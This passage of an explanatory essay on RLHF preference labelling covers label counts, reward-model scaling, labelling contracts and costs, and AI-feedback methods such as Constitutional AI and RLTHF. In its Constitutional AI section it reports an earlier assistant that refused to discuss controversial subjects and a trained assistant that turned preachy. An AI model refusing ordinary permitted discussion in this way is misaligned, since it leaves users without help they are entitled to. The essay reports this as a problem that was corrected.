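On Reddit posts, the model trained on the most labels easily beat the one trained on the fewest but lost to the one in between. On news articles, it lost to the one with the fewest and beat the one in between. ROUGE scores rose with the number of labels on Reddit, but the 15,000-label model scored highest on news. The researchers attributed at least some of this to noise, since training runs varied a lot and repeating them with human labellers was expensive. The policies also mostly copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought label quality was limiting the policies' performance.

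These results show no clear gain from more labels, but they don't rule one out. Noise across a few training runs could easily hide a gain as small as the 1.1% per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues later measured.

### From one task to a general assistant

A summariser has one job. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted a model that would follow almost any written instruction. They started with OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The training data for the result, InstructGPT, had three parts:

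- About 13,000 prompts with answers that showed the desired behaviour.
- About 33,000 prompts for which labellers ranked several of the models' answers.
- About 31,000 prompts without any human labels, for the reinforcement learning stage.

Labellers ranked between four and nine answers for each of the 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so there were between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total. These pairs are far from independent. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half of what 36 separate yes-or-no answers could carry. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data) after one pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented this.

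Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This dropped to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples, so prompting achieved some of the improvement without further training. We would expect this if GPT-3 could already give the kind of answers labellers preferred.

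The labels also affected the model's behavior well beyond the cases people had judged. More than 96% of the data was in English, but InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about computer code. The team took this as a sign that the model had generalized the idea of following instructions. Without such generalization, it would have needed labels for each kind of request. The evidence came from trying out examples rather than from a controlled measurement, but it fits the forecast by Leike and colleagues.

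### Millions of votes that nobody had to buy

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model what people write. Votes on websites also show what people like. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used this kind of information in an extra training stage called preference model pretraining. After ordinary pretraining, they trained a reward model on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that removed suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the model on a small dataset for the task they cared about.

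They tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on summaries, common-sense questions and ethical judgements. With 500 pairs for the final task, the extra stage clearly helped models above about one billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. This supports the first mechanism fairly directly, because a model has to be capable enough to learn reusable features, and those features are most useful when there are few task labels. The method still depended on people, because it used millions of judgements they had already made for free in place of labels that a company would have to buy.

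Anthropic's researchers used the same stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They still found that each doubling of the number of comparisons raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea in *WorldPM* with 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and models of up to 72 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on three other preference datasets. The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer, with and without training on the forum pairs first. The "human choice" columns use public votes on chatbot answers.

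| Pairs for fine-tuning | Code, without forum stage | Code, with it | Human choice, without | Human choice, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 60.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| 100,000 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| 800,000 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

On code, the forum stage added 8.5 points with 7,000 pairs but only 1.3 with 800,000. Using 7,000 pairs with the forum stage gave a better result than using 100,000 without it. The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so these results don't show exactly how many new labels the forum votes can replace. The benefit was also much smaller for human choice.

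Wang and colleagues found a similar split before any fine-tuning. As they added forum data, the largest model improved steadily at recognising correct answers and spotting planted errors. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, didn't improve on any of the tests with a correct answer. On questions of taste, no model kept improving. One likely reason is that the models came to favour long answers less, while some of the people and AI systems whose choices made up the tests favoured them.

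### Does preference training change only style?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues showed in LIMA that 1,000 example answers could turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, adding more labels should soon stop helping. But LIMA used written answers rather than comparisons, so it is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

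The hypothesis was also vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it measurable by looking for the shortest computer program that gets a pretrained model to a given level of performance. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights, all of which count towards its length. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for Olmo3, a 32-billion-parameter model, to reach 72.2% on school mathematics problems. None of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% without such help.

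A little information can bring out most of an ability, but getting the rest can take far more. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, performance on the same problems levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. This partly reconciles the hypothesis with its critics, who had pointed out that performance often keeps rising with more training data.

A short program may take a lot of data to find, so its length does not measure how many labels are needed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted only the length of the finished program, and the search for it could draw on a much larger dataset.

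Two other results from 2026 suggest that the amount of evidence needed is also small for some tasks. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), a language model read a few preference pairs and wrote a specification, a set of instructions for another model to follow. With ten pairs, the specification beat training with DPO on five of seven datasets, and adding more pairs brought no reliable gain. But it lost on a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation at five of the six sizes tested. The judge and the model that wrote the specifications were both Gemma models, so the judge may have favoured them. *CDRRM* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging answers. Its average score was 85.6 with 1,000 training samples and 86.0 with 12,000.

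There is also evidence that later training changes more than the format of answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared what models represent about a text with the judgements they give when asked about it. Training after pretraining changed early-layer weights and affected the quality of the judgements. In some models, less of the relevant information was available where the answer begins. The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents the text, but not for the model as a whole.

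Labels can therefore change more than "style". It is more defensible to say that a few labels are enough when they select something the model can already do, which includes a lot of useful behaviour.

### When the prior is weak or wrong

If pretraining is what saves labels, better pretrained models should need fewer of them. Testing this takes experiments that vary both the size of the model and the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model, which had also supplied the labels, measured how good the chosen answers were. For all three sizes, the best result followed this formula closely:

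gain = a + b × √(log M)

Here M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. According to the formula, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons gives 41% of the improvement that comes from going from 600 to 300,000, with less than 2% of the added labels. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

This is good evidence for steeply diminishing returns, but we cannot tell from the shared formula whether the larger models needed fewer labels to reach the same quality. The number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, from two prompts for 600 comparisons to 1,000 prompts for 300,000, so some of the gain may come from a wider range of prompts. And because the labels came from another model, the experiment does not show what the curve looks like for human judgements.

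Larger reward models seem to produce better policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied language models that give their verdicts as text. When these models answered without reasoning first, the policy gained about 136 Elo points with each doubling of reward model size, enough to win about 69% of comparisons with the weaker policy. The benefit was less regular for models that reasoned first, and one with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 14 billion. The experiment varied model size rather than the number of labels, so its results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it directly.

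In *VaPR* (2025), stronger models needed more data to improve much. It trained models that work with both images and text on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 preference pairs. The older LLaVA models improved a lot with the first 3,000 pairs and less after that. The stronger Qwen models improved only modestly at first and gained more from the larger datasets. The researchers think a strong prior may take more labels to shift. Another possibility is that the Qwen models already avoided the easy mistakes, and the remaining ones took more data to correct.

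A prior can also be wrong for the new task. Askell and colleagues found a small example in their forum data, where training on simple good-or-bad judgements gave better results than training on full rankings, by about 5% with 500 pairs for the final task and 2% with 5,000. Their explanation was that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order, some of which it has to unlearn if the new task ranks things differently.

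*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the problem affects values as well. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language models, differed systematically in the values they favoured. The researchers traced these differences to the pretrained models. They also trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and the differences remained. A team could therefore collect enough labels to get good average accuracy and still have a reward model that favours values its labellers never chose.

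How many labels pretraining saves depends on the judgement being taught. Labels for cheerful writing can build on features the model already has. There may be much less to build on when the labels teach a new company policy or a specialist's unwritten standard, or when they train a robot without comparable pretraining. A model with a strong bias in the wrong direction may need extra labels to overcome it.

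## Why did companies buy labels in large batches?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues calculated the cost of training one of their Atari agents. Training took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost about $700 a month, or roughly $25 for the day. The labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as paying people with no special training to provide the labels.

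The reward model had already cut the human feedback by a factor of about a thousand. Without it, the same agent would have needed about $36,000 of labour. Halving the remaining labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total, or 30%. With free labels the run would still have cost $25, so a perfect selection rule could have made it only about 2.4 times cheaper.

This result depends on the judge being paid the minimum wage. If the judge were a specialist paid $100 an hour, the five hours of labelling would cost $500, and halving the labels would save 48% of the total. The estimate also leaves out the researchers' own work on a system that needs human answers during training.

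### Training that waits for people

An algorithm that chooses its questions one at a time needs each answer before it can choose the next question well, but people don't answer at a steady rate. In the 2017 experiments, a hopping robot made irregular progress because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did only about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Mistakes and disagreements between contractors may explain part of this gap. The researchers also suspected the uneven pace of labelling, because a burst of answers covers only what the agent is doing at the time.

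Ziegler and colleagues tried fully online collection with language models, so labellers judged the current policy's text while the policy was still training. Their program kept at least 1,000 requests waiting at all times and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. It was scheduled to collect three quarters of the labels gathered during training by the halfway point, and it paused training whenever the labellers fell behind.

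This produced better summaries than collecting every label at the start, but the team had three complaints:

- The software was complicated. Label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran together, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run.
- Debugging was hard. The team could rarely change one part on its own, and often had to switch to offline collection to find a fault.
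- Quality control was weak. Scale AI had to check labels very quickly, and by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

Scale tested its workers by hiding questions with known answers among the real ones. The text in these test questions came from the original model, so as the policy changed, its writing looked less and less like the tests. A worker could in principle spot the tests and take care only over those. The finished models copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Copying is easy for a hurried labeller to check, and the team blamed the online set-up for their failure to notice and penalise it.

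One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The labellers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run.

For future work, they proposed collecting labels in batches. People label a batch of the starting model's outputs, the team trains a reward model on those labels and freezes it, and the policy trains against the frozen model. People then label a batch of the new policy's outputs, and the cycle repeats. Labeling a batch can take far longer than answering an online request, which leaves time to check the labels before the reward model trains on them.

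Companies that buy labels in batches can still use active selection. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that researchers had already studied active learning in batches at length. Once the policy has written a pool of answers, an algorithm can choose which of them people should judge. It might pick the answers the reward model is least certain about, those whose labels would change the reward model most, or those least like the examples people have already labelled. Something else must explain why companies didn't use selection more.

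Developers may have bought labels in large batches partly because they had simpler ways to get more data from each labeller. A person has to read the prompt before judging any pair of answers to it, so Ziegler's team and Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers several answers to each prompt at once. Someone who ranks nine answers reads the prompt once and each answer once, while judging the same 36 pairs separately would take 36 readings of the prompt and 72 of the answers. The 36 pairs give the reward model overlapping information, but ranking the answers together saves reading without a selection algorithm. A program that shows only the most informative pair for each prompt loses this saving.

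### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

The best documented large purchase is Meta's. For Llama 2, the language model it released in 2023, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It had started by buying written example answers but stopped at 27,540. The team checked 180 of these against the model's own answers and found that the model's were often just as good. The team therefore moved more annotation effort to comparisons.

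Each annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers, picked the better one and marked how much better it was. The two answers came from different versions of the model, and Meta also varied how random the model's word choices were. Meta had annotators compare pairs of answers rather than rank longer lists because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones.

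Meta therefore got its variety from instructions and settings. This left little room for the kind of selection the robot researchers used, because a prompt didn't exist until the annotator wrote it. A program could still have generated several answers and shown the most informative pair, but the annotator would have had to wait while it did.

The weekly rhythm came from the policy's progress. As Llama 2 improved, it wrote different kinds of answers, and a reward model that had never seen such answers could quickly become less accurate. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons from the latest models before each new round of training. The batches also grew as more annotators joined and became faster:

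| Batch | Comparisons in this batch | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 |

The reward model's accuracy was still rising after 1.4 million comparisons, and Meta took this as a sign that more labels would improve it further. But returns could still have been diminishing steeply. Suppose each doubling of the dataset adds the same amount of accuracy, as Stiennon and colleagues found on a smaller scale. Meta's dataset doubled 5.7 times between the first batch and the seventh, with about 275,000 new labels. It doubled only 2.3 times between the seventh and the last, with more than 1.1 million. An average label added after the seventh batch would therefore have improved accuracy about a tenth as much as one added between the first and the seventh.

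A rising curve therefore shows that Meta still had more to learn from people, but not whether the last batch was worth its price. The test also became harder as the models improved, because they more often produced two answers of nearly equal quality.

### What a contract looks like in 2026

Human comparisons now cost much more than the Atari labels did. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the book on RLHF, puts the 2026 price of a comparison at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. Specialists can cost far more. Recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which comes to $100 for a comparison that takes 15 minutes.

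In another chapter, *Preference Data*, Lambert writes that a smaller contract is worth about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons, which the vendor delivers weekly. The buyer throws away a larger share of the labels from the first weeks, when the two sides are still refining the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

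For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, buyers have to book workers weeks ahead. Vendors schedule their workers much as AI laboratories schedule large computing jobs, so a team that would rather collect its data later can't always postpone. If its training software isn't ready when the labels arrive, the labels become outdated. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of these datasets probably never contribute to a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of doing business.

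Active selection is hard to fit into such a contract because the buyer has to decide how many labels to order before finding out how many the algorithm saves. A team that orders half as many labels and finds that selection doesn't help may have to wait weeks for the rest. It is safer to order the usual number and hope that selection improves the model, but that doesn't reduce the label bill. If selection made each label as useful as two, the team would gain as much as it would from doubling the number of labels, which improved accuracy by about 1.1% in the experiments by Stiennon and colleagues.

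Companies accepted these prices because the labels could improve a model that had already cost much more. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. Training the largest InstructGPT on written examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning run took 60, so together they used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. The researchers gave no separate price for their labels, but wrote that data collection and computing, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

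They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. A manager who accepted this would have looked for ways to use more human feedback, and would have given lower priority to a method that reached the same quality with fewer labels.

### What would half the labels save?

To see when selection is worth the trouble, take an invented team that has $500,000 to spend on 100,000 comparisons at $5 each. Suppose that active selection would give it an equally good reward model with 50,000, which saves $250,000. The costs on the other side are:

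- Two engineers spend a month building and testing the selection system, which costs $50,000.
- The program generates and scores ten candidate pairs for each one that people judge, as the 2017 system did. At one cent per pair, 500,000 pairs cost $5,000.
- The extra steps make the next model a week late.

The cost of that week depends on what has to wait. For a small team, it might be $40,000 in salaries and rented machines. A larger team might have reserved 2,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each, which cost $672,000 a week even when idle. In the last column of the table, the larger team has a $50 million contract, so it saves 100 times as much on labels and has 100 times as many pairs to score.

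| | Small team | Large cluster | Large cluster, large contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on labels | $250,000 | $250,000 | $25,000,000 |
| Building the system | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Scoring extra pairs | −$5,000 | −$5,000 | −$500,000 |
| One week's delay | −$40,000 | −$672,000 | −$672,000 |
| Net result | +$155,000 | −$477,000 | +$23,778,000 |

With the smaller contract, selection loses money for the team with the large cluster if it causes a delay of more than about two days. Computing on this scale is common at leading companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $228 million a week. At that rate, the $195,000 that our team saves, before subtracting the cost of the delay, would pay for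 less than nine minutes of computing.

That comparison exaggerates the cost, because late labels wouldn't stop all of Anthropic's research. The company shares its computers among all its work, so other jobs could use the idle machines. If 1% of the computing had to wait, a week's delay would cost about $2.3 million, and the saving would cover about 14 hours of delay.

Selection might even save time. If the same workers have to judge only half as many pairs, they could finish in three weeks instead of six, and a team that can start training as soon as it has enough labels might finish earlier. This is less likely if the vendor delivers on a fixed schedule, or if the program has to retrain the reward model before choosing each new batch.

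### Labels chosen for the previous model

The calculation above assumes that the team uses its labels once. A company that trains a new model every few months would like to reuse them, but selecting pairs with an algorithm can make that harder. The algorithm picks pairs that are informative for a particular reward model, often from the outputs of a particular policy, and the next model may have different weaknesses.

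Suppose that prompts come in ten equally common types, and that the current reward model's predictions are uncertain for two of them, poetry and tax. With 50,000 labels, selection puts 20,000 on each of those two types and 1,250 on each of the other eight. A random set of 100,000 labels would have 10,000 on every type. Selection is a bargain for the current model, because it provides twice as many labels on poetry and tax for half the money.

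The company then switches to a new pretrained model, and the new reward model's predictions are uncertain on law and chemistry. The selected dataset has only 2,500 labels on these subjects, while the random one has 20,000. The team may have to buy most of the missing 17,500. Buying all of them at $5 each would cost $87,500, about a third of what the team saved the first time, so two or three such changes could use up the saving.

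There is some evidence that preference data suits some models better than others. Lambert says that models differ in how they write, and that comparisons of answers from a closely related model are more dependable for training. In the robot experiments by Shin and colleagues, the best selection rule also depended on the training algorithm. Neither observation shows how much value selected labels lose when a company uses them for a new model.

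Meta's experience suggests that the loss may not always be large. Its reward models also learned from about 1.5 million public comparisons, many of which compared text that Llama 2 had not written. Meta found no sign that these did harm and kept them in the training data. It still needed new labels every week, which shows that randomly chosen labels become outdated too. If a company will buy a new dataset for each model anyway, it loses little by tailoring the dataset to its current model. Reuse matters more to a company that keeps adding to one dataset for years. It could select part of each batch to suit the current model and draw the rest at random, in case it changes models.

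### Large budgets and scarce labels

Companies with larger budgets have more reason to care about label efficiency, because saving the same percentage of labels saves them more money, as the last column of the table shows. With the $50 million contract, selection would pay for itself if it saved 2.5% of the labels. The cost of delay can explain why a team with a small contract and expensive computers ignores selection, but not why a company with an enormous label bill would.

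Some bills appear to be very large, although the public figures are rough. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), an article on a recruiting company's blog, cites Time magazine's estimate that each major laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on data from people. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Two people familiar with the finances of Handshake, one supplier, told The Information that it had nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*).

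These totals cover much more than comparisons. AI companies have paid billions of dollars to professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their field, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). In one project it describes, several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then lists of what made the answers ideal, and each task took hours. Active selection of pairs would save nothing on that work, so we can't apply a percentage saving in comparisons to the whole $1 billion.

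Even so, labour has probably become a smaller share of the total cost. It made up 59% of the cost of an Atari agent in 2017. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $12 billion a year on computing for training, research and internal use. If it also spent $1 billion on human data, that would be only about 8% of the combined total. The comparison is loose because the $1 billion is an older estimate for a typical large laboratory, not Anthropic's own figure. But it helps explain how label efficiency could stop being the top priority even as the possible saving in dollars grew.

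The size of the bill and its share of the total don't show that labels are plentiful. A company may spend $1 billion because each extra label is still worth more than it costs. There are several signs that labels are scarce. Lambert reports that vendors can't organise enough workers to meet demand and favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and that newcomers may struggle to get data quickly. Lambert also writes that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The laboratories would have little reason to do so if anyone could buy as much data as they wanted.

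We also know little about how these companies choose what to label. Collecting preference data is one of the most secretive parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data along with their methods for collecting it. Some of the largest buyers may already be using active selection without having published about it.

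## What changed when AI models began to give the feedback?

A language model can also judge which of two responses is better, for a small fraction of what it costs to pay a person to do it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They called the general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

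Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so an earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. To fix this with human feedback, the company would have had to change the instructions and buy new labels. Its researchers instead wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them.

### How a model labels a pair

The assistant first had to produce responses worth comparing. The team gave it requests meant to provoke harmful answers, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant answered, criticised its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. It did this four times per request, and the team then trained a new assistant on the rewritten answers. The comparisons came next:

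1. The new assistant writes two responses to the same request.
2. A second model, the judge, receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two responses, marked A and B. One principle asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The prompt also contains a few worked examples.
3. A program reads the probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B" as its answer, and rescales them so that they add up to 1.
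4. The reward model trains on these probabilities, and reinforcement learning continues as it would with human labels.

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.15, with the rest going to other words. After rescaling, the label is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If p is the reward model's predicted chance that A wins, the loss for this pair is:

loss = −0.8 × log(p) − 0.2 × log(1 − p)

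The loss is lowest when p is 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a plain label for A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels.

They also let the judge reason in writing before it answered. This helped it recognise the better response, but the reasoning usually ended in a firm choice, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The team kept them between 0.4 and 0.6, which meant the reward model was trained towards a gap of at most about 0.41 between the two responses' scores. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

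The reward model trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the labels. In tests with crowdworkers, the new assistant was less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities.

Part of this advantage came from a change in the test. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained their objections over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The other assistant had been trained to a different standard, because its older human labels came from workers without that instruction. The result doesn't show that the model was a better judge than a person with the same instructions, but it does show how much easier it is to change the standard when a team can rewrite a principle and run the model again.

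### Human and AI labels on the same tasks

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI labels more directly. They took existing datasets of human comparisons and had PaLM 2 Large, a language model, label the same pairs. They trained one small policy with the human labels and another with the AI labels, and asked people to judge the policies' outputs.

The judge's answers depended partly on the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest version of PaLM 2 in 56%. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, the label for A is 0.55.

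In the table, the policy columns show how often people preferred the policy's output to the starting model's. For harmless dialogue, they instead show the share of responses that people rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model. The last two columns show how often each reward model agreed with human choices not used to train it.

| Task | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels | Reward model, human labels | Reward model, AI labels |
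|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The policies did about equally well on the first two tasks, and the one trained with AI labels did better on the third. Yet the reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on every task. The accuracy test favours the reward models trained on human labels, because its answers come from the same datasets as those labels. Accuracy can also be a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. Another test on summaries compared reward models trained on two sets of AI labels. One was 77.9% accurate and the other 74.2%, but people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate model 59% of the time.

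PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, slightly above the 73 to 77% agreement between people in the same project. But Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, and those are probably easier to judge.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the method to build *UltraFeedback*, a large public dataset, because researchers outside the big companies could rarely afford one. They collected 63,967 instructions. For each one, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote a response. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed a written description of each score, explained its scores, and rated all four responses together so that it would apply the same standard to them. This produced about a million scores and 340,025 comparisons.

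A reward model trained only on these comparisons agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four test sets. Adding human datasets to the training data raised this to 71.0%. The gain was 7.2 points on summaries, where the added data included human labels for the same task. It was only 0.1 points on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, which was not part of the added data. Human labels therefore helped mainly with the kinds of judgement they covered.

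### What a one-cent label does to active selection

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Lambert's 2026 prices were less than $0.01 for an AI label and at least $1 for a human label. At those prices, 340,000 comparisons like those in UltraFeedback would cost less than $3,400 from a model and at least $340,000 from people.

At one cent per label, an AI judge removes most of the financial reason to select queries. Selection saved the hypothetical team $250,000 on human labels by reducing the comparisons it needed from 100,000 to 50,000. With AI labels, the same reduction would save $500, but the team spends $5,000 generating and scoring the 500,000 candidate pairs it selects from. The judge could label all of those pairs for the same $5,000. Selection might still give the team better training data, but it would cost more than it saves on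 AI labels.

If every pair already has a cheap AI label, paying a person to confirm that label adds little. Human labels are most useful on the pairs that the AI labelled wrongly.

### Principles, rubrics and checks

With AI labels, people make fewer judgements, but each one can affect far more of the training data. A badly worded principle can affect thousands of labels, not just those from one crowdworker. Bai and colleagues found that when they trained the assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in answer to most harmful requests. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses, which seemed to improve its behaviour.

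People also have to check the judge. Suppose they label 1,000 random pairs and agree with the judge on 78% of them. The margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, whether the judge has labelled ten thousand pairs or ten million. At $1 to $10 per label, the check costs $1,000 to $10,000. But if only 2% of the pairs are about law, the sample will contain about 20 of them, and a judge that is usually wrong about law could still pass.

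Some of the human work no longer involves comparing responses. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a model checks a response against each of them. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The response must list exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and should use engaging language. If a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 1, a response that meets the first two scores 8 out of 9, and that score can serve as the reward. Models often write the rubrics too, so people may only write the instructions for producing them. Lambert reports that training with rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

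For tasks such as mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this as replacing subjective preferences with rewards that can be verified externally. A mathematics answer might earn 1 point if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. People still have to supply problems, solutions and tests, but nobody has to compare responses.

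An AI judge can also score responses directly during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues had a small model rate each summary from 1 to 10 and used the rating as the reward. They compared this policy with one whose reward model had learned from the same small model's comparisons. People preferred the summaries from the directly scored policy 60% of the time.

### Sending the hard cases to people

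Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combined AI labels with a small number of carefully chosen human ones. They used two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of Reddit summaries. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, a program subtracts the score of the response GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it preferred.
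3. The program sorts the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts patterns the reward model learned from the other pairs, so the program reverses it without asking anyone.
4. People label a batch of the pairs that come next, where the gap is still low and the AI label is often wrong.
5. The program leaves doubtful AI labels out of the next training set, includes each human label four times, and trains a new reward model. The cycle then repeats.

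The team ran this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. For conversations, human labels on 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, human labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. On conversations, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with random selection, and on summaries it was 5.3 times as large.

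This is active selection used for a new purpose. Christiano and colleagues started with no labels and looked for the pairs whose labels would improve the reward model most. Here every pair already has a label, and the algorithm looks for labels that a person would change. If the AI judge is right 75% of the time, a person who checks 1,000 random pairs will correct about 250. If that person instead checks 1,000 pairs from a group where the judge is right only half the time, they will correct about 500.

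Besides finding the right pairs, the method had to repeat the human labels and leave out doubtful AI ones. In a test that started from labels by GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without either step, accuracy reached only 75.8%. The human corrections had little effect when the wrong AI labels still outnumbered them.

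The researchers also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often the evaluator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each policy's output to the starting model's.

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
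| All human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

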